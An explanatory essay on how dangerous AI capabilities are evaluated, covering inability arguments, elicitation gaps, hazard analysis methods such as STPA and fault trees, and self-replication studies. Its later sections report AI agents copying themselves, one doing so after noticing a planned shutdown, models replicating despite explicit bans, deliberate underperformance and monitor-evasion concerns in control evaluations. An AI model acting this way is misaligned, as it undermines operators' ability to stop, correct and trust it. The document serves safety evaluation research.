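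Barrett and colleagues note objections to both steps. They say the argument assumes, without evidence, that the three parts are a complete definition. An argument that a system lacks the ability requires only that each listed part be necessary, so an incomplete list would not by itself defeat it. But they also suggest that an agent might try many possible configurations by brute force without understanding its situation, which would cast doubt on whether every part is necessary.

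The objection to the second step is more serious. Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false a "defeater", and one defeater in this case is that a misaligned AI without situational awareness "can still cause harm". If that is true, even perfect tests of the three parts could not establish that the system is safe, because there would be a route to harm that avoids all of them. The safety case, which was built to try out a method, does not demonstrate such a route. The defeater therefore shows that the argument has not established a necessary step, which is weaker than showing that the step is unnecessary.

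### The elicitation gap

Failure on a necessary step is reassuring only if the model would still fail with better prompts, tools or training. The difference between the performance testers measure and what the model could achieve with these improvements is called the elicitation gap. Small gaps compound across a chain of steps. If better elicitation raised each of the four original scores in the data theft example by 0.1, their product would rise from about 0.30 to about 0.50.

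METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, addressed this problem in a 2024 example protocol for measuring autonomy. It asked testers to use the best-performing version of the model and its supporting software, and to find out why each unsuccessful run had failed. Real failures reflect a limit of the model, while spurious ones are easily fixed, for example by correcting a misleading instruction or a fault in the supporting software. METR suggested that testers had done enough to bring out the model's abilities if another team could not quickly and predictably improve its results. Because developers or thieves might improve a model after the evaluation, METR also recommended adding a safety margin to the measured score.

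METR had access to OpenAI's o1 models for about ten days, which was too short to resolve the models' spurious failures. A small amount of work on the agent software substantially improved performance, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.

In later guidance, Goemans and colleagues go further, recommending repeated rounds of work on prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning until testers see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little gain. They also suggest watching public leaderboards for techniques the testers may have missed. Even then, tests may underestimate what a better-equipped attacker could do with the model, such as a government that can fine-tune it on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues therefore want thresholds low enough that some improvement after release would not make the system dangerous.

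The number of attempts a test allows should also match the threat. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts where the threat involves them, as in coding. An attacker who can run a program a hundred times may need it to work only once, so an average success rate would understate the danger. The post also recommends that developers offer outside evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

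Fine-tuning is the usual answer to doubts about whether prompts bring out a model's full ability, but it can also fail to do so. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* identifies "boring" technical failures as the main concern. A model may do a task better by a method no human would use, so training it to copy human demonstrations can hide its best performance. It may also need more training examples than the testers have. Apart from these technical failures, a model may underperform on purpose.

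### When low scores stopped reassuring evaluators

Defenders of capability tests can accept most of these criticisms and still point out that a safety test does not have to predict performance on the whole task exactly. It can test a skill much easier than causing the harm, which leaves a wide margin for error. In an example from Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an AI that does badly on a biology quiz seems unlikely to help anyone create a bioweapon.

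The arithmetic supports this defence. If a step is necessary and a well-elicited system succeeds at it 1% of the time, the system can complete the whole task in at most 1% of attempts, however the other steps depend on each other. METR used similar reasoning in its 2024 protocol, which rated models by the length of task they could handle. It judged that a model rated below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and called this a very conservative limit. Even if poor elicitation had hidden much of such a model's ability, the model would still have been far from able to carry out a catastrophic attack alone.

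That margin depended on models being weak. Around the beginning of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Signs of this had already appeared in biology. Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. That score did not prove that the model was dangerous, but developers could no longer cite poor performance on the test to argue that it was safe.

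Inability arguments did not disappear within the year. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one about scheming for its Gemini 2.5 model. Barrett and colleagues argue that it was not purely an inability argument, because it relied on the quality of Google's own oversight, which a company that buys the model does not get. By August 2026 they thought that inability arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They based this judgement largely on one incident, and it does not rule out such arguments for weaker models or for harms that remain far beyond current systems. They agree with Shlegeris that inability arguments are becoming harder to make, though not on the date.

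Developers who can no longer show that a model is unable to cause harm have to show that something would stop it. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that they then have to claim the AI cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it closely. Control evaluations test this claim by assuming that the AI is trying to defeat its safeguards and checking whether it could succeed. The test has to include the monitoring, the permissions and the people who respond to an alarm, as well as the model's skills. Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to depend on such tests.

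## Defining a hazard before measuring it

An inability argument works backwards from a harm to something the harm requires, so it has to begin with a description of the harm. This is a good reason to take seriously the claim that people must define a danger before they can measure it. The strongest version of the claim is that if the builders of a test never say what it measures, no result can show that the test is wrong. Two experts can then agree about every score and still disagree about whether the system is dangerous, and more testing will not resolve this if they mean different things by "dangerous".

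### Four levels between an idea and a score

Social scientists have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, because they study things such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and which people define in different ways. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that AI evaluators borrow from them. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which separates four levels:

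- The background concept is the broad and partly conflicting set of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition, which states what observers should look for and how the observations combine.
- The instrument is the procedure for making the observations, such as a set of tasks, guidelines for graders and a scoring rule.
- The measurement is the result.

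Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. A systematized version might choose a few groups, list linguistic patterns such as comparing people to animals, and add up how often each pattern occurs. The instrument might be a team of trained annotators with written guidelines. Leaving common slurs out of the patterns would be a flaw in the definition, while a software bug that dropped one pattern from the total would be a flaw in the instrument. Keeping the definition separate also lets people who cannot read the code, such as members of the groups concerned, argue about what the definition should include.

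"Runaway self-sustaining AI" has an equally broad background concept. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) collects definitions of the closely related term "loss of control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires systems to be operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If a company cannot stop its model today but will certainly be able to next week, it has lost control under the EU's wording but not the report's. Some writers also include a slow version, in which people come to depend on AI so heavily that they stop overseeing it.

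Systematizing the concept requires choosing a definition. For example, a system could count as a self-sustaining runaway if at least one copy still works 30 days after its operator first tries to shut it down, and nobody has knowingly paid for it or maintained it in the meantime. The instrument could be a simulated internet with servers for rent, play money, and a team of defenders with the operator's powers. A program would check every hour whether any copy still responds. If copies lasted the full 30 days in two out of 20 runs, the measurement would be 10% for that model with that agent software against that team.

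The builders would then have to check whether they had measured what they intended, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation. One way is to test cases with known answers. The definition correctly excludes ordinary backup software, but it might include an old computer worm. A worm can survive on neglected machines for years after people start removing it, while the machines' owners unknowingly pay for the electricity. This is a problem with the definition, so improving the simulated internet would not fix it. The builders could accept that a worm is a runaway, or they could add a condition, such as requiring the system to overcome obstacles its author did not foresee.

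A checklist for the same danger might score a model on how well it copies itself, avoids shutdown and earns money, then average the scores. The people who built the checklist would have answered the same questions without writing the answers down.

| Question | Explicit definition | Averaged checklist |
|---|---|---|
| How long must the system last? | 30 days | As long as the longest task happens to take |
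| Does anyone resist it? | The operator does, throughout | Only in tasks that include a defender |
| What help may it have? | None from people who know what they are helping | Whatever the test software provides |
| How do the results combine? | Every condition must hold | A high score on one skill makes up for a low score on another |

The rule for combining scores can change which model ranks as more dangerous. Suppose one model scores 100 on copying itself, 0 on avoiding shutdown and 100 on earning money, and another scores 60 on all three. The averages are 67 and 60, so the first model looks more dangerous. If a runaway needs all three skills, however, only the second model could become one, because the first cannot avoid shutdown.

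According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the measurement instrument. Annotators for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, received only a general definition of a stereotype. They had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts. They could contradict one another without anyone noticing, yet the tests still produced precise scores.

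### Starting from the parts or from the loss

Safety engineers also have to choose whether to start from a system's parts or from the outcome they want to prevent. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each known part of a machine can fail and traces how each failure would affect the whole machine. In fault tree analysis, according to PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis*, the engineer starts with an undesired "top event" and looks for the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could cause it.

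According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned away from quantitative risk analysis after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. It relied instead on FMEA and other qualitative methods, and its use of fault trees began to grow only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Like FMEA, a component checklist starts from items its builders already know. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the most explicit example of the opposite approach. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method in four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and on the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands to something and receives feedback from it. They then look for commands that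 would be unsafe if given, omitted or given at the wrong time. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Leveson and Thomas have strict rules for describing a hazard. The description must name the whole system and the condition to prevent, as in "aircraft violate minimum separation standards". It must not contain the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular. It also must not mention a component, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard and not a hazard itself. They exclude components because analysts who name a cause at this stage easily overlook less obvious causes later.

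A description that follows these rules is a hazard specification, which states what the system would do or cause without naming the parts that make it possible. The rules would separate the forum reader's three properties, because self-replication is a cause, escape from control is a hazard and harm is a loss. A hazard specification for this danger might read "an AI system continues to run after its operator has ordered it to stop". This would cover a system that copied itself, one that persuaded an employee to ignore the order, and one that kept running on a forgotten server. However, testers cannot run the sentence as a test, and they still have to think of ways it could come true.

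### An accident in which every part worked

The case for starting from the hazard is strongest when an accident happens without any part failing. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. It was meant to slow its descent with engines and shut them down as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. The small fault tree below is based on their account.

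- **Top event: the engines stop 40 metres above the surface.** This happens if all three of these conditions hold:
  - the legs vibrate as they unfold, and the sensitive sensors signal a touchdown;
  - the software is already running at that moment;
  - the software stops the engines when it receives a touchdown signal.

None of these is a fault in a part. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. The developers had started the software early to spread the processor's work more evenly, and it was supposed to stop the engines on touchdown. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) attributes the accident to a controller's false belief. The computer had registered the spacecraft as being on the ground and gave a command that would have been correct there. This is the most probable explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the lander sent back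 no data from its descent.

An analysis of separate failures would miss the hazard shown in the tree. For example, if the sensors, the computer and the engines each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%. But if the tree's three conditions held on every flight, the lander would crash every time, however reliable its parts were.

The tree is easy to draw after the accident. Beforehand, an engineer working down from "the engines stop too early" would have had a reason to ask what else could produce a touchdown signal, but would still have needed to know about the vibration. A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows the same limit. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that the plant had a standard series of barriers against runaway reactions, so the hazard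 was already known. During a restart, a protection system closed as designed to keep liquid out of the exhaust gas system, which trapped gas whose pressure was rising. No physical control failed before the reactor burst. The designers and operators had believed that the chemical they were heating could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of an earlier catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again.

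Defining the hazard therefore did not protect against a false belief about its causes. It is also uncertain how much more top-down analysis finds in practice. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas wrote that in every comparison to date, STPA had found all the accident scenarios identified by older methods, and many more. In 2026, Leveson wrote more cautiously that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She developed the approach, so her caution carries some weight. The comparison she rates most highly concerns a fertiliser plant, where an experienced team used an older method that examines deviations from a plant's intended operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

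### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned STPA into a guideline for analysing how people develop and deploy an AI system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied the more specific danger posed by an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed it. They modelled a generic company from public documents and did not claim to describe any particular one.

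The analysis defines loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to code, infrastructure or evaluations in time to prevent serious harm. Because time is part of the definition, the analysis also examines delays. One of the hazards is that the company's safeguards do not match the abilities of the model it is using. For example, a monitoring delay of 30 minutes may be short enough for one agent but much too long for a faster one. One unsafe command is an order to stop the agent that arrives after the agent has done damage. This can happen even with competent staff and working equipment, because an approval procedure is slow or an alarm waits in a queue.

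No test of the model alone would reveal such a delay, or the gap that opens when a company upgrades its agent overnight but leaves the monitoring software adjusted to the previous model. Both models' scores could be accurate, and the monitoring could have worked perfectly for the old model. Carlucci and colleagues considered FMEA and fault trees but set them aside, partly because they trace accidents to failures of individual parts. Fault trees also assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

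Their analysis shows that starting from a hazard leads people to different questions, but without operational data from any company, they could not show that the hazards they found are real. They also acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would probably draw the system differently and find other hazards. Language models suggested many of their candidate scenarios, which may have skewed the selection. A top-down analysis therefore also depends on the analysts' imagination, but readers can at least trace each scenario back to a stated loss and dispute it.

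*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed. In established industries, safety management begins with the system, its setting and its hazards, and continues from early design until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not only because it did not crash in tests.

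Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards first, but they concede that nobody has settled which ones. Their example is goal misspecification, in which people give a system a goal that differs from what they want. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, which one influential proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only at that scale, and who decides. Their worked example does not answer this, since it takes its two "hazardous events" from earlier work on AI safety cases. One of the two, a model's capability in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, does not fit their own definition of a hazardous event as something that happens.

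### When a list is enough

Outside AI, some lists work well. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and much of their work is counting and weighing a few substances. The agency measures against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out that a country could build a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

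Counting fissile material works because a nuclear explosion requires a chain reaction in it, so every bomb needs a substance that inspectors can look for, whatever the weapon's design. But inspectors still have to find the material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme in Iraq that their checks on declared sites had missed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

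Chemistry has no such bottleneck. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that largely determine what chemical companies must declare and what inspectors routinely check. But the prohibition does not depend on the schedules. The treaty treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules and is legal at a waterworks, but it is a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb.

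This definition was useful in the case of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. When attackers used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, no Novichok was on the treaty's schedules. The treaty's members added them only with effect from June 2020, but the weapon was illegal throughout because the general definition already covered it. The schedules were useful for inspections, because inspectors can identify a chemical in a sample much more easily than they can establish what its owner meant to do with it.

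The difference between the two treaties suggests a condition for relying on a list. Let H be the hazard and L₁ to Lₙ the items on the list. The list can rule out the hazard if

H → (L₁ or L₂ or … or Lₙ)

which means that the hazard cannot occur unless at least one listed item is present. If inspectors find none of the items, they can conclude that there is no hazard, provided that their tests would have detected an item before there was enough of it to matter. The items don't have to be dangerous in themselves. Power stations use fissile material too, so its presence alone does not prove that a country is building a bomb, but its absence rules one out.

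For nuclear weapons, physics supports the arrow in the formula, but the arrow does not hold for chemical weapons, because a chemist can always make a new poison. The chemical treaty therefore needs its general definition to cover whatever the schedules leave out. Dangerous AI seems closer to the chemical case. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to fissile material because every AI needs it, but countless harmless programs need it too, and the amount needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. A particular harm may still have its own bottleneck, in which case a short list of tests would be enough for that harm.

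The formula also supports the claim that defining the hazard matters, since nobody can defend the arrow without defining H. A checklist without a hazard specification may happen to satisfy the condition, but its builders cannot know whether it does.

### Thermometers without a theory

The best-known argument against defining a quantity before measuring it comes from the history of the thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that early researchers had to solve. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature at each point, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

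They escaped it gradually. People began with the feeling of hot and cold and built simple instruments, without numbers, that mostly agreed with it. Once they trusted these instruments, they could use them to correct the feeling. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the instrument gives a single reading. Numerical scales followed, based on fixed points such as the boiling point of water. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another and rejected types that disagreed among themselves. In the middle of the century, Lord Kelvin developed the first definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Researchers adopt an imperfect standard, learn from it and use what they learn to improve it.

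Supporters of careful definition similarly allow work to begin before a definition is perfect. Wallach and colleagues note that practical matters such as cost often lead researchers to revise a definition. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts that the list of hazards need not be final, since later steps may uncover new ones.

AI evaluators lack two advantages that the thermometer makers had. The thermometer makers could easily boil water whenever they needed to check an instrument. AI evaluators can use smaller incidents as lower points on their scale, but they have no example of its upper end, because Carlucci and colleagues count no catastrophic losses of control so far. Measuring water also doesn't change how it boils, whereas developers train models to do better on known tests.

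The thermometer makers also worked from a definition, though this is easy to miss. Because they had stated openly that water boils at a fixed temperature, others could show that the claim was not quite right, since water without dissolved air can pass its usual boiling point without boiling. The makers could then correct their standard by using the steam above the water, which gave a steadier reading.

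Researchers can therefore start measuring before they have a definition. A rough idea of danger is enough to begin with, and early results may help them define it. But they need an explicit definition, even a provisional one, by the time anyone uses a score to decide whether a system is safe. Under the 30-day definition of a runaway, a surviving computer worm would force its authors to change something, whereas without a written definition they could explain the worm away and leave the test as it was.

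### Two attempts to define dangerous AI

A few months before the LessWrong essay that started the dispute over checklists, von Wendt (2022) posted *Where are the red lines for AI?* on the same site. He imagines drafting a global law against "dangerous AI" and asks what it should prohibit. He wants to define the necessary and sufficient conditions for an AI to threaten humanity's existence. He argues that if people understood these conditions as well as they understand the danger of eating unknown mushrooms, most would refrain from building such a system even without a law.

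He rejects human-level general intelligence as the dividing line because a system with superhuman skill in strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it could not recognise a picture or control a robot. He suggests seven properties that could make an AI more dangerous: a broad range of abilities, complexity, opaqueness, knowledge of the world, strategic awareness (an understanding of itself as part of the world it plans in), a tendency to change over time, and computing power.

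Von Wendt begins the post by asking for an abstract definition and ends it with a list of seven components. He does not claim that any of them is necessary or that together they are sufficient, and he leaves open how to measure them and whether any has a threshold. His post is weak evidence that working backwards from an abstract danger, as the LessWrong reader later proposed, can easily lead back to a checklist.

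His most useful decision was to exclude access to the internet, robots or people from the seven properties, because an AI that would be dangerous with such access should count as dangerous without it. He writes that dynamite is dangerous even when no lit match is nearby. This decision fits Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard, which assumes a worst-case environment. It also guards against declaring a model safe and then widening its access.

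One critic objected that dynamite has its full explosive power when it leaves the factory, whereas a learning system can acquire dangerous abilities through long contact with the outside world. On this view, access can help make a system dangerous as well as give it the opportunity to do harm. Von Wendt replied that he had meant only that restricting access does not make a dangerous system harmless. The critic's point still matters for testing, because testers who evaluate a model before it has had such contact may learn little about what it will become.

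Another commenter questioned whether human-level ability would be enough to make an AI dangerous. An AI trained to predict what a skilled person would do next, and then do it, might match people in most fields and still behave like a person. The commenter considered adding agency to the list but thought the concept was too vague and already partly covered by strategic awareness.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a much narrower definition. It assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the agents these companies used internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them.

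METR's definition comes close to a hazard specification because it describes a state of affairs without specifying the skills an agent needs to bring it about. It requires neither self-replication nor actual harm. A company could in principle check for a rogue deployment by comparing the agents running on its computers with those that staff have authorised. But the definition sets no minimum size or robustness. Two agents that run overnight on a company server without anyone's knowledge meet it as fully as thousands of copies that resist deletion, so METR had to judge those two properties separately.

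## Self-replication: from a definition to tests and results

Years before METR assessed rogue deployments, one of its researchers proposed a stricter definition of runaway AI, and several teams have since run experiments on the danger it describes. Together, the definition and experiments are probably the fullest trial so far of the LessWrong reader's proposal to describe a runaway AI first and derive the tests from that.

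The work began with the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* and tested AI agents for the abilities it covers. The agents failed so many simple tasks that the team considered the risk low. On an earlier version of its website, METR gave "This AI model can't autonomously replicate" as an example of a simple safety argument that people can check by experiment. It is an inability argument, so it depends on a correct account of what replication requires.

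Hjalmar Wijk, one of the team's researchers, gave such an account in a 2023 forum post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*. He called it a rough attempt, no more authoritative than a talk at a lab meeting, and said he spoke only for himself.

### The definition

Wijk began with the outcome he feared, in which an AI makes money, buys computing power with it and installs more copies of itself. The AI overcomes obstacles and either hides from the police or secures itself against fairly serious attempts to shut it down. Nobody can test in a laboratory whether a system would escape shutdown for years or accumulate billions of dollars, so he looked for a lower threshold that testers could check, at least in principle.

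The agent starts in an unmonitored data centre. It has internet access, some money, its own software and its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. To meet the threshold, it must be able to do all of the following without human help:

- earn more than it spends on its own upkeep and computing;
- use the money to obtain more computing power;
- install its weights and software on new machines and fix the bugs that come up;
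- adapt to changes in the world since its training;
- combine these steps to produce copies that start with roughly the resources it had itself;
- become plausibly resilient to people who try to stop it.

The requirement about starting resources matters because a copy with no money and no spare computing power may run for a while but cannot copy itself. The number of copies would then stop growing after one generation.

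Four assumptions make the threshold easier to reach than the feared outcome. Wijk called them conservative because they err towards classifying a system as dangerous.

1. The agent only has to go from one copy to a few. Testers assume that an agent able to do this could go on to make many.
2. Its resilience only has to be plausible. Wijk suggested that an agent should either be good at hiding its traces or be able to obtain computing power in several different ways. He was not confident that either would be enough in reality.
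3. The agent only has to cope with modest changes, roughly those a year might bring. A website it relied on may close, or a few banks may tighten their checks. It doesn't have to survive a new internet on which every user must prove that they are human.
4. Where a realistic test would be illegal, harmful or very expensive, testers assume that circumstances favour the agent.

The starting point is generous too. The agent already sits in an unmonitored data centre with its own weights, so the definition doesn't cover how it would steal them from its developer and escape. It also leaves out harm, the third property in the LessWrong reader's proposal. An agent that paid its bills by designing websites and never hurt anyone would still meet the threshold.

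### From the definition to a list of tasks

Even this reduced test would be expensive and involve many judgement calls. Wijk therefore proposed sets of smaller tasks with clear results, and sorted them by how they relate to the definition.

Wijk expected almost any agent capable of ARA to be able to do the "necessary" tasks. In one, the agent has to find and fix a minor bug in its web browsing tool, a program of a few thousand lines. In another, it has to install GPT-J, a small and now old language model, on a rented server and check that the model produces text. An agent might replicate without taking these exact steps, for example by hiring a person to install the model, but he thought any route would require the same skills at a higher level.

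The "borderline" tasks are harder, and an agent might not need all of them. One, based on a real advertisement that offered about $2,000 for the work, is to build a website with booking and payment functions for a simulated client. Another is to train a small vision model to recognise a circle in very noisy images.

An agent that passed every necessary task would still be a long way from ARA. The tasks don't test earning money and barely test adapting to serious obstacles, and their obstacles are much simpler than those a real system would meet. Wijk also sketched tasks that would probably be sufficient, such as building a web browser that works with the vast majority of popular sites. He considered these impractical as tests because real-world difficulty is very hard to reproduce in a contained exercise.

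Wijk based a limit that a developer could adopt on the borderline tasks. The developer would write a more detailed set of tasks of about the same difficulty and ensure that nobody could build an agent from any of its models that completed more than some fraction of them, such as 50%.

A limit of this kind is a score on a checklist, so success at programming tasks could make up for an inability to earn money. Wijk partly dealt with this by suggesting that success at even a few borderline tasks should lead to closer investigation and ideally to a better set of tasks.

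### A reproduction number

The definition describes what one agent can do, but the danger depends on what happens to a population of copies. Epidemiologists summarise an outbreak with a reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for AI would be the expected number of working copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. Wijk's post contains no such number, and the figures below are hypothetical.

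R = attempts per day × chance of success × days before shutdown

Suppose each copy tries to replicate once every five days and succeeds 30% of the time. If defenders delete each copy after 10 days, a copy makes two attempts, and R is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If they take 20 days, a copy makes four attempts, and R is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

If R is 0.6, the copies die out. One original leads on average to 0.6 copies, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 including the original. If R is 1.2, the average number grows by 20% each generation and is about six times as large after ten generations. The threshold is R = 1, which these copies reach if they survive for about 17 days.

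The agent's success rate is 30% in both cases, so a threshold on that rate alone could not distinguish them. Whether the agent's copies spread or disappear depends on how quickly cloud companies, the police and other defenders find them, which no test in a laboratory without those defenders can measure. The agent's skill still matters, because copies that hide well survive longer.

A single trial can also mislead. If a copy makes four independent attempts to replicate, each with a 30% chance of success, it leaves no successor about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Other lines end in later generations, so about 60% of lines that start from one copy eventually die out, even though R is 1.2. Even in a perfect simulation, a tester who released one agent and watched its copies disappear would learn little about whether the next one would spread.

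R is also useful for comparing definitions. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that pays for its own operation, works without human oversight, adapts, and moves or copies itself between machines so that no single actor can easily shut it down. An agent that always left one successor and then deleted itself could meet this definition for years. Its R would be 1, so it would persist without multiplying. Wijk's definition, by contrast, requires an agent to be able to increase the number of copies.

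### Agents told to copy themselves

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that AI systems could already replicate themselves. They used a narrower definition than Wijk's: the system had to create a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it had access to.

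The researchers built 32 agents from openly available models and gave each ten trials. They told the agent to replicate itself and supplied the login details for a second, isolated environment on the same physical server. The agent had to log in, transfer its weights and software, install anything else the copy needed and start it. The researchers had deliberately left some required programs off the installation list, so the agent had to notice that they were missing. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting. The time limit was two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones.

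Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70% of their trials. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times in ten. Success rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models. No model with an average LiveBench score below 39 replicated itself.

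This is good evidence for the installation part of the definition and some evidence for adaptation. It is no evidence about earnings, because the agents paid for nothing, and very little about obtaining computing power, because the researchers provided it. Pan and colleagues also tried harsher conditions, such as too little disk space, and scenarios in which an agent had a reason to avoid shutdown, and they reported successes in each. In one case, an agent copied itself during an unrelated task after noticing that people intended to shut it down. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

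Ten failures in a row don't rule out that some of the 21 agents that never succeeded could do so in other trials. An agent with a 26% chance of success would fail ten independent trials in a row about 5% of the time. If it made an attempt every five days and lasted 20 days, that success rate would give an R of 1.04.

Pan and colleagues contrasted their findings with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested subtasks of replication separately and concluded that their models posed minimal risk. Public rankings placed those models well above the ones that replicated themselves at Fudan. If the comparison is fair, the subtask tests missed an ability to complete the whole task, as the stronger form of the LessWrong objection predicts. Pan and colleagues suspected that the earlier testers had not brought out the models' full ability.

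But the tasks differed. The Fudan agent gained access using login details it already had, whereas OpenAI's tests included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's involved an account with a real cloud provider. The companies had also published too little about their agent software for anyone to repeat the tests. The contrast could therefore come from easier tasks, better agent software or a real difference between performance on the components and on the whole task, and the published results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

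### Agents with another job to do

An agent that can copy itself on request may have no tendency to do so unprompted. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory studied that tendency. They gave each of 21 models a job to do in the kind of cluster companies use to run online services, and never mentioned replication.

In their first setting, the agent ran an overloaded service and had to restore it to health. Adding copies of itself was a legitimate solution, and three running copies were enough. In the second, the agent had to keep its service continuously available while an automated process kept shutting copies down. The researchers considered the correct remedy to be setting up a new deployment outside the one that was shrinking. They gave each model ten trials per setting and recorded how often it made more copies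 than the job required, which they called the overuse rate.

| Model | Overuse when overloaded | Overuse under threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

The first two models made at least one copy in every trial of the first setting, so a test of capability alone would have given them the same score. Their overuse rates were at opposite extremes, and the order reversed when the setting changed. A developer who tested only the first setting would have picked Claude Sonnet 4 as the more cautious model. This is strong evidence that a propensity score describes a model in a particular situation, although ten trials are too few to estimate the percentages precisely.

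The copying is much weaker evidence that the agents wanted to survive. Nobody told them to copy themselves, but their job was to keep a service running, and human administrators also add copies when a service is in trouble. Making too many copies may show poor judgement about servers. Zhang and colleagues found that models often made fewer unnecessary copies when they reasoned before acting. In one recorded case, a model checked whether its new copies had started working before adding more.

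The researchers also tried forbidding the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then replicated in 20% of trials instead of 90%. When they added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown and replacement, the figure rose to 30%. The rise was only one extra trial out of ten, but they interpreted it as a worrying tendency to ignore rules for the sake of self-preservation. In their published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating under the ban, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, which contradicts their statement that the Claude models obeyed completely.

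Most of the difficult conditions in Wijk's definition were absent. The agents already had permission to use the cluster, which supplied the computing power. A copy included the weights only if the model was openly available. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, it consisted of just the agent's software and settings. Every such copy still sent its requests to the developer's servers, so the developer could have stopped them all at once. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later risk report, includes copying the weights in its definition of self-replication and uses the same two scenarios.

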